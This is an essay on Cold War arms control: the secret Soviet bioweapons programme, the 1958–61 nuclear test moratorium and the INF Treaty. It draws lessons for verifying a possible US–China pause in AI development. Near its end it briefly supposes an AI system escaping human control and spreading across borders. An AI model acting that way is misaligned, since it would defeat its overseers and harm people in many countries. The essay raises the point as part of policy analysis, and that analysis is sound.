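The Soviet programme began in 1928. According to one of its scientists, it was achieving so little by the late 1960s that military commanders considered closing it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. At the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion. The aim was to use new genetic engineering methods to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics.

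Much of this work went to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that answered to the General Staff of the armed forces. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so Biopreparat's laboratories and factories did not stand out. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories stood ready for a major war with the United States and could have begun producing biological agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but the stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified.

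The number of staff is less certain. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States, estimated a total of about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. He assigned about 40,000 to Biopreparat, 15,000 to the military institutes and 10,000 to the Ministry of Agriculture. Only 9,000 of the Biopreparat staff were scientists and engineers. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme in 2012, estimated 65,000, including support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Alibek's three largest groups also add up to 65,000, so the two estimates may not be independent. Most Soviet documents on the programme remain secret, and the two historians relied largely on interviews with scientists from its civilian side, who knew little about decisions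 at the top.

### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals. Workers at a military microbiology facility there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and run the machines for several hours without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. American intelligence agencies suspected the facility was the source but could not prove it.

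In 1988 Soviet physicians presented the false explanation in the United States. They described 96 cases and said all 64 deaths were from the intestinal form of the disease, which people catch by eating infected meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and thought the account plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Meselson had been asking to visit the city for years and got there in June 1992.

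In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak without the missing records, using gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to pay compensation. They mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military facility. Farther out along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown along that line for most of Monday 2 April and hardly ever for the rest of the month. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had started reserve training that Monday at an army base next to the facility.

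The study established where the anthrax came from, but not what the facility had been doing with it. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine, which the convention allows. The amount that escaped, between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, could have come from either a vaccine laboratory or a weapons factory. Establishing the source of the accident, which killed dozens of people, took 15 years, the fall of the Soviet Union and a visit to the city.

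### A defector, an admission and failed inspections

The decisive evidence about the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described a far larger programme than Western governments had known about. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Central Committee papers to trace the reaction in Moscow. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry gave way. After the American and British ambassadors protested in May, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme. In August the foreign minister,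 Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

Hoffman considers it unclear how much Gorbachev knew before May 1990. Leitenberg has no doubt that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal when he denied its existence to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Gorbachev's acceptance of foreign inspectors at missile sites under the INF Treaty of 1987 did not predict how he would handle the biological weapons programme.

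Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. He promised to end it but did not remove the officers who had run it. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open biological sites to one another. Kelly (2002) explains in *The Trilateral Agreement* how the arrangement failed.

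American and British teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, all on the civilian side. At three of them they found traces of work done since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for lines that could fill weapons. They found no conclusive proof, since every site could also have served peaceful purposes. Where two suspicious plants shared grounds, Russia let the visitors see the second only if they gave up a visit somewhere else. It never opened the military laboratories.

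Russia also insisted on visits of its own, and its inspectors went to three sites in the United States and one in Britain. The drug company Pfizer, which owned two of the American sites, feared for its trade secrets and would not let the Russians in until Vice-President Al Gore intervened. In July 2001, partly because of the industry's anger, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the convention. The talks on the protocol ended that year without agreement, and UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, doubts that another protocol of the same kind is obviously desirable. Openness reduces a government's reasons to fear inspectors more than it reduces a company's.

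### Why Moscow cheated

Much of the pressure to expand the weapons programme came from scientists who wanted money for biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, saw that the West was far ahead in genetics and concluded that only a military programme would get the money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

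Soviet leaders were receptive to the two men. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, feared a war with China after border clashes in 1969, and habitually copied new American weapons. Brezhnev was pursuing better relations with Washington and could use a secret military programme to reassure opponents of that policy at home. Because the convention had no inspectors and the civilian microbe industry offered good cover, the leadership could expect to escape detection.

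Many people in the programme also believed, or heard others claim to believe, that the Americans were cheating. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union must do so too. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets suspected that Washington had closed its military laboratories but moved the work to universities and companies, which a tour of the closed laboratories could not disprove. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this suspicion was wrong but did not necessarily tell others.

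American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

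It is unclear whether the deception made a difference. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history, and it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that the operation may have led to a massive expansion of the work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both views could be right if the deception enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have built anyway.

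Leitenberg also notes that the Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The false messages arrived during the months when Soviet leaders were deciding. This is largely guesswork, but the scientists and generals seem to have had enough reasons of their own, and the deception probably made their case easier to argue.

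Moscow also probably would not have held back if the United States had kept its weapons. The Soviet programme was four decades old, and Smirnov could have pointed to a real American threat instead of a false one. Nixon's decision may even have helped the Soviet officers who wanted to close the programme, since it suggested that the weapons were useless. There is little sign that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion, though it failed to stop it.

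### Whether the Soviet lead brought dominance

For almost twenty years the Soviet Union developed a weapon of mass destruction that its main rival had given up and that NATO was poorly prepared to defend against. This gave it no visible power over the United States. The Soviet Union lost control of Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in December 1991, while the programme still existed.

The weapons had a short range. The Soviet military had sprayers for medium bombers, and bombs that scattered smaller bomblets, but neither could reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Leitenberg rejects reports of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile for lack of evidence. The weapons also acted slowly, so an army hit by anthrax could have gone on fighting for days. At Sverdlovsk, the most common delay between infection and illness was nine or ten days, and one victim fell ill only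 after about six weeks.

Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas how they thought the General Staff meant to use the weapons, though none of them had clearance to see the plans. One use they described was to kill enemy survivors of a nuclear war and destroy their crops and livestock, so that the Soviet Union would recover first. Others were to disable ports and airfields behind the front in Europe, or to offset China's much larger population. The first use would have come only after nuclear deterrence had failed. In a war that had not yet gone nuclear, a biological attack on NATO large enough to matter militarily would have risked an American nuclear response.

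Secrecy limited the weapons' value further. Moscow could not use them to deter or threaten anyone while it denied having them, and admitting to them would have exposed the violation. A hidden lead could be useful only as a surprise in war, and the Cold War ended without one. The lead therefore brought no dominance in peacetime, but the Cold War provides no evidence of what would have happened in a long conventional war in Europe or on the Chinese border.

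The known victims of the programme were Soviet citizens. They included the dead of Sverdlovsk and the victims of a smallpox outbreak in the early 1970s. According to Zilinskas, the outbreak began when virus from an open-air test drifted onto a research ship. A scientist on board carried the disease to the port of Aralsk, where it infected 11 others and killed five. Later work could have done much more harm, because the programme tried to make contagious diseases harder to treat and developed a method for mass-producing the Marburg virus, which can kill more than 80 per cent of those it infects.

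Some of the danger remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. Western aid helped to convert many civilian facilities, and Leitenberg finds that almost no weapons technology spread to other countries. But the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and Zilinskas presumes that they still hold the engineered strains. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and says that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

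### How far the comparison with AI holds

China trails the United States in AI today, as the Soviet Union did in biological weapons in 1969, but the United States would give up far more by slowing down its AI than it gave up then. Nixon renounced a weapon that his own government considered nearly useless, and American companies and universities remained free to develop the biotechnology behind it. Frontier AI is valuable to the armed forces and to much of the civilian economy, and both use the same models, so limits on developing more capable ones would hold back medicine, software and military planning together.

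An authoritarian rival would gain more from a lead in AI than the Soviet Union did from its lead in biological weapons. It could use better AI every day to design products, analyse intelligence or break into foreign networks, without starting a war or revealing how good its best system was. American nuclear weapons made a biological attack look suicidal, but they are of little use against cheaper products or data theft. The Soviet failure to turn a secret lead into dominance is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese lead in AI would be harmless. It does count against the assumption that a lead in any frightening technology brings power by itself, since a state must also be able to deliver the technology, threaten others with it and survive their response.

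The difficulty of proving restraint applies more directly to AI. If American companies announced a pause, Chinese officials might suspect that the work had moved to classified laboratories, much as Soviet officials suspected that American germ research had moved to universities. An intelligence agency that tried to mislead China about American AI could deepen this suspicion without the negotiators knowing. Inspectors would have one advantage they lacked with Biopreparat, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory. But AI companies, like Pfizer, have trade secrets to protect and could resist foreign inspectors just as strongly.

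The comparison with AI also applies to accidents. When the United States stopped its own programme, it removed the risk of an accident like Sverdlovsk at home but did not make Soviet laboratories safer. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk accident stayed local. An escaped smallpox strain or an AI system outside human control might spread to other countries, and a careless country's mistake would then also harm rivals that had taken precautions.

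The closest AI equivalent of Nixon's decision would be to renounce one use of AI, such as designing biological weapons, while continuing to develop the technology. A democracy could do this alone and lose little, even if China cheated, but this would not slow frontier AI development.

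## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing nuclear weapons, as far as anyone could tell, without a treaty or inspectors. Most nuclear explosions are much harder to hide than the Soviet Union's biological weapons, which stayed secret for two decades because outsiders could not see into its laboratories. The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons, as China is in AI today, and it was the first of the three to resume testing.

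### How the pause began

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Public fear of fallout grew after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests and challenged the other two countries to do the same.

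President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about how to respond. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. A group led by the physicist Hans Bethe argued that a halt by both sides would also keep the United States ahead, because by the end of the year the country should lead in nearly every weight class of weapon. Eisenhower thought endless testing offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

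That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a control system could detect most tests. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (Eisenhower, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate from 31 October, but John Foster points out in his foreword to Ogle's Energy Department history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), that it never agreed to a moratorium.

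All three countries rushed through more tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower declared on 7 November that this continued testing released the United States from its offer, but that the United States would hold off on tests for the time being. From then on the pause consisted of separate decisions not to test.

### The dispute over inspections

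The Geneva experts thought that 170 land-based posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. An explosion in the air produces sound waves and radioactive debris that travel far beyond a country's borders, but an underground one may produce only a tremor. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look just like a five-kiloton test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* To tell an earthquake from a test, inspectors would have to search 100 to 200 square kilometres of ground each time.

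The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors. The Soviet Union at first demanded a veto over inspections. After it dropped that demand, the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow. In 1960 the United States and Britain wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, about a fifth of the unidentified tremors above an agreed size, and the Soviet Union offered three. The United States and Britain lowered their demand to 12 in 1961 and later to between eight and ten. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to accept five, but the Soviet Union never offered more than three and for about a year offered none.

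The number of inspections greatly affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and they always recognise a test when they visit the site. With 20 inspections, they would have a 20 per cent chance of catching a single secret test and a 68 per cent chance of catching at least one in a series of five. With three inspections, the chances would be 3 and 14 per cent. Good intelligence about where to look would improve these odds. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought that an inspection was very unlikely to succeed even at the right spot.

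The United States became less confident during the talks that it could detect tests. Early in 1959 Washington announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than the experts had thought. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off in a huge cavity would shake the ground much less, so in theory a 100-kiloton test could look like a half-kiloton one. About 1,715 Soviet earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a half-kiloton test. Such a cavity was barely practical, since even a 10-kiloton test needed one of about a million cubic metres. The earthquake figures were also wrong. The Soviets had rightly disputed them, but the American work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. By then the new data had made Washington look as if it wanted a way out of the talks.

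Better seismology might not have been enough, because Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded inspectors as spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower hoped inspection would open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off applied here too.

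The two sides came closest to a treaty in the spring of 1960, when they agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests and to refrain from those while scientists studied how to detect them. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit failed.

### Two different promises

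The pause depended on Soviet and American promises that did not match. In August 1959 the Soviet government resolved not to test again unless the Western powers did. Four months later Eisenhower (1959), in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced that the American commitment would expire on 31 December. After that, the United States would consider itself "free to resume" testing and promised only to give notice first. It would also continue weapons research in its laboratories.

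Neither promise covered France, which exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. Ogle recounts that the chief Soviet negotiator accused the Americans and British of dragging out the talks so that their ally could test, and warned that more French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume its own. According to a White House paper from early 1962, held by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the French tests had not bothered Moscow until it began to object on other grounds. They were probably more of an excuse for resuming tests than a cause. If Washington and Beijing agreed to pause AI development, companies in a third country that kept training larger models would provide a similar excuse to resume.

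By the summer of 1961 both leaders were under pressure to test. The American military chiefs had been asking to resume since February, and a Gallup poll in July found the public in favour by more than two to one. Some critics suspected the Soviets of testing secretly underground, but a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky could not tell whether they had. The panel concluded in its *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* that three or four years of extensive secret testing could put the Soviet Union ahead, but that the United States could safely wait before deciding whether to resume. At the end of July Kennedy ordered preparations for tests that would begin no earlier than 1962.

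At about the same time, Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb and that the growing crisis over Berlin strengthened their case. He said he had consoled them by saying that the Americans would resume testing, which would free them to do the same. Each government could see that the other might soon resume, and in an assurance game that possibility is reason enough to race.

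### The Soviet resumption

The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence had learned of the announcement only shortly before. The first bomb exploded on 1 September, less than two days later, and American sensors picked up the sound almost immediately.

The Soviets exploded 45 bombs in 65 days, by the count in Foster's foreword, and 14 of them exceeded a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT). On 30 October they set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, although the UN General Assembly had urged them not to. The flash was visible 1,000 kilometres away. American estimates were higher, at 58 megatons in 1962 and 63 in the foreword.

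The Soviet test series could not have been organised in a few weeks, and Kennedy said in a March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, that secret preparations had been under way for many months. Outsiders could see the explosions but had not seen the preparations. Bethe led another panel that analysed the tests, and its January 1962 report identified three bombs that seemed to be 1958 designs and several that differed markedly from earlier ones. Soviet designers had evidently kept working during the pause, as American designers had.

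Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion. The first of these tests took place in Nevada ten days later. He had wanted it to be larger than the first Soviet test, which yielded at least 100 kilotons, but it yielded only 2.6. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did.

The delay did less harm than officials had feared. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage but could lose it in two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. Kennedy told the public that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains but not superiority. An official committee found in August 1963 that further Soviet progress on small fission weapons had not significantly altered Soviet military capabilities. The United States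 had years to respond because new warheads take time to turn into deployed missiles. A secret advance in AI could produce an advantage much sooner through recursive self-improvement.

The Soviet Union also had more to gain from testing because it was behind. A Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American official in September that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. He said the Soviet Union had held 70 tests and the United States over a hundred, though the American total was closer to 200. The pause had preserved the American lead, as Bethe had predicted, so Washington had good reason to keep it and Moscow had good reason to leave. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats the pause as real cooperation between rivals, but lists domestic pressure to test and doubts about verification among the reasons it failed.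 A mutual halt in AI today would likewise keep China behind the United States.

### A broken promise or the end of a pause

Kennedy said the Soviet Union had "callously" broken its moratorium, and Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* also says it did. Foster's foreword supports a different reading, since Khrushchev had agreed in 1958 to talks but not to a moratorium. There was no treaty to violate, and Washington had declared itself free to resume testing 20 months before the Soviet Union did so and was making its own preparations.

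The Soviet pledge of August 1959 was still in force when Moscow resumed testing, and neither the United States nor Britain had done so. Moscow could claim to have kept the pledge only if France counted as one of the Western powers and its first bomb counted as a resumption, which is a strained reading. The Soviet Union broke its own public promise, though not an agreement with the United States. This is a much weaker example of cheating than the biological weapons programme, because Moscow announced the tests beforehand and carried them out openly. It tells us little about whether the Soviet Union would have kept a test ban treaty it had signed.

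A leader who breaks a public promise may face an audience cost, which is political damage at home or abroad. Fear of that damage helped to keep the United States from testing first, even after its commitment expired. The Soviet Union did suffer such damage when it resumed testing in 1961. TIME reported protests by Danish workers and by groups in Tokyo and London whose anti-nuclear campaigns usually criticised the United States. A Nigerian trade union leader asked how Moscow could have campaigned with Africans against the French tests and then resumed its own. Khrushchev went ahead anyway, so foreign opinion was a weaker restraint than a treaty that both sides wanted to keep would have been.

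### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

On 3 September 1961, two days after the first Soviet test, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, with each country using its own equipment to monitor compliance. Khrushchev refused. Over 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers together exploded more than 200 bombs. In 1962 the West offered a choice between a treaty that banned all tests and required inspections, and one that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but required no inspections. Moscow rejected both.

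By July 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and Khrushchev had quarrelled with China and wanted to isolate it. He now accepted the narrower treaty but still refused inspections, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963.

When one side refuses inspection, an agreement can safely cover only what the other side can detect from outside. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned the tests that produced sound waves, debris or other signals beyond the tester's borders. Earthquakes could conceal an underground test, and Moscow did not accept intrusive on-site inspection of its weapons until the INF Treaty of 1987.

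The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still did some good, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere. A provisional American government study completed in 2001 suggested that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans. But the arms race continued, and underground testing became routine. China and France never signed the treaty, and conducted more than 70 atmospheric tests between them.

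If China refused to allow inspectors under an AI agreement, satellites could still spot the construction of very large data centres, and customs records might reveal chip imports. The agreement might therefore limit the size of data centres but not the work done inside them. Developers would then have a reason to move to smaller sites and more efficient methods, much as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground. Detection of underground tests improved, and by 2003 monitors could very probably detect any above one kiloton. AI training may instead become harder to detect as it becomes more efficient.

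### Readiness to resume

A state that complies with a pause can also protect itself by staying ready to restart. If it needs eight months to restart, a rival that breaks the pause can make progress alone for that long. Cutting the delay to two weeks leaves the rival with little to gain and less reason to break the pause. The United States was slow to resume testing in 1961 because it had dismantled most of the equipment and organisation behind its tests.

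Kennedy considered promising to prepare for atmospheric tests but to hold them only if the Soviets tested in the atmosphere again. He rejected the idea because, as the White House paper explains, first-rate scientists in an open society will not keep working on an experiment that may never happen. The paper compares such preparation to planning an invasion of North Africa with no date set. Kennedy concluded that a permanent standby was impossible and decided never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

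The United States nevertheless kept such a standby after the 1963 treaty, because the military chiefs had made their support for the treaty conditional on it. Under a programme called Safeguard C, it kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing until 1993, at a cost of between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars. Maintaining a standby had seemed impossible, but it became easier because underground tests gave the scientists real work. The programme was never used, so it is unclear how well it would have performed. Foster warned in 1985 that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require.

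Readiness might be easier to maintain during an AI pause than it was during the test moratorium. Companies could use their chips to run existing models and have their researchers work on safety and ordinary products, so few people would be left idle. But China could do the same, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a country was preparing to respond to a breakout or to start one. The Soviet Union was ready to test in August 1961, and the United States found out only when the Soviets were about to announce that they would resume testing.

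## The INF Treaty and unequal cuts in missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. This is the best-known case of an authoritarian state bargaining away a weapons advantage. Because Moscow was ahead in this class of missile, the case is most relevant to a future in which China leads in AI, but it is also relevant to the present, when the United States has more to give up.

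### The SS-20 and NATO's response

In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing its old intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20. The new missile carried three warheads instead of one, and was easier to hide because it was mobile. It could hit most of NATO's European members from Soviet territory, but hardly any of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains that NATO had no missiles or aircraft in Western Europe that could strike Moscow in return. European governments feared that an American president would not risk New York to save Bonn, and that Moscow might use this doubt to intimidate them.

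The Soviet advantage seems to have owed more to the arms industry than to strategy. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton quote a former Central Committee official as saying that a few men in charge of defence and the arms industry approved the SS-20 without expert advice, while the missile factories pushed for it.

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries from 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. Its members thought Moscow would not bargain away the SS-20 unless it faced a similar threat. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. Many peace activists thought he had designed the offer to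 be refused. Moscow's first offer was to stop adding SS-20s if NATO deployed none of its new missiles.

The plan was hard for democracies to carry out. Nearly three million people protested across Europe in October 1983, and the Dutch government postponed deploying its share of the missiles until 1988. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, which resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

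At their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a limit of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. But the Soviet Union would sign only if the deal also limited long-range weapons and missile defences. It dropped this condition in February 1987, and in July Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban. The treaty of 8 December 1987 banned all Soviet and American land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional.

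### What each side destroyed

The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives these totals.

| Range | Soviet missiles destroyed | American missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

Almost four fifths of the difference came from the shorter-range missiles, which the United States had not deployed. In April 1987 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted on the right to build as many of these as the Soviet Union had. Gorbachev preferred to scrap the whole class. He even gave up 239 new SS-23s, which by the Soviet account flew only 400 kilometres, too short a range for the treaty to cover. His generals criticised him for it.

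The imbalance was greater in warheads. The missiles Moscow destroyed, including 654 SS-20s, could have carried about 3,150 warheads, against 846 for the American ones. But the treaty let both sides keep the warheads and did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range missiles at Europe instead. Moscow gave up its advantage in one class of weapon but could still destroy every city the SS-20 had threatened. A country that led in AI would have no such fallback if it accepted limits on its best models, though it might accept equally lopsided limits on a single use of AI.

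The timetable also made the bargain safer. Both sides had three years to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, but after 29 months neither could have missiles that could carry more than 200 warheads in total. The side with more therefore had to make its extra cuts first, and both sides then went down to zero from the same level.

### How the inspections worked

The treaty required each government to declare every missile, launcher and base, with coordinates and site plans, and to update the data every six months. Its text, which the U.S. Department of State reproduces in *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, lists 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers at Greenham Common in England, for example. Inspectors then visited the declared bases to count what was there, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned to check that bases reported closed had actually closed.

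Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared and formerly declared sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. Khrushchev had offered at most three a year in the test ban talks. Five NATO countries agreed to admit Soviet inspectors to American bases on their soil, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. The two sides carried out more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

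The two sides needed a different way to distinguish a permitted missile from a banned one that looked like it. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled a legal long-range missile with a stage that resembled one in the SS-20, so American inspectors could monitor the factory's gates continuously for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah that had made Pershing motors. For the first three years, either side could also ask the other to open the roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles and display the missiles in the open within six hours, so that satellites could see them.

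These arrangements eased the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors mostly counted weapons that would soon be destroyed, and at the factories they stayed at the gates, so they learned little that would help in a war. But they could not search undeclared sites, and the inspections ended on schedule in May 2001 although the ban was permanent.

### Why Moscow agreed

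*The INF Treaty* (Nelson and Anderson, 2019) credits American and NATO deterrence and diplomacy with getting Moscow to negotiate. The new missiles did frighten Soviet leaders. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought it lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership, but Soviet leaders did not believe them. The deployments also gave the United States something to trade, since all 677 intermediate-range missiles it destroyed were of the two types NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy.

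But the deployments first led the Soviets to walk out of the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired and hardened the Soviet position. Soviet policy changed only after Gorbachev took power.

If China led in AI, the American deployments suggest that democracies would need something China fears or wants before asking it to slow down, and that they should not give it away beforehand. But they might find it hard to copy NATO, because the United States already knew how to build missiles and could field new ones four years after deciding to. A country that is behind in AI cannot catch up just by deciding to, so it might have to bargain with something else, such as access to chips. Today China is behind, and officials in Beijing could likewise conclude from the treaty that they should build first and negotiate later.

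A second explanation is economic weakness. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media describes a Soviet economy that could no longer sustain its armed forces, and Gorbachev believed that the arms race was ruining the country. This explains why he wanted to end the arms race better than why he accepted this particular bargain. Scrapping missiles that the state had already paid for could save only so much, and economic weakness had not led his predecessors to accept the zero option. A state leading in AI would probably feel less economic pressure, because AI, unlike missiles, also earns money.

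In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, and Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the INF Treaty was all he could salvage from that plan. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, whose own studies had changed its view of nuclear war. Soviet doctrine called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe, but the studies found that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. The General Staff could still see an unequal cut as a good bargain, because removing nuclear missiles from Europe would get rid of the Pershings and preserve the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

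The timing of the Soviet concession was political. In a memorandum of 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Reagan, weakened by the Iran-Contra scandal, would sign nothing without a bold Soviet initiative. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a concession would soften the reaction in Europe. On 26 February, the Politburo agreed to separate the missile talks from the rest of the package.

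A Chinese government that led in AI might likewise accept unequal limits if it came to think that its most advanced systems endangered China itself. Foreign governments could do little to change its mind, but they could prepare for such a change. The US government was not quite ready when Gorbachev offered in April 1987 to eliminate both classes of missile worldwide. Shultz apparently had no instructions that allowed him to accept, and NATO did not endorse the idea until June. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete verification system for AI in advance, so that governments can quickly close its gaps once they have the political will.

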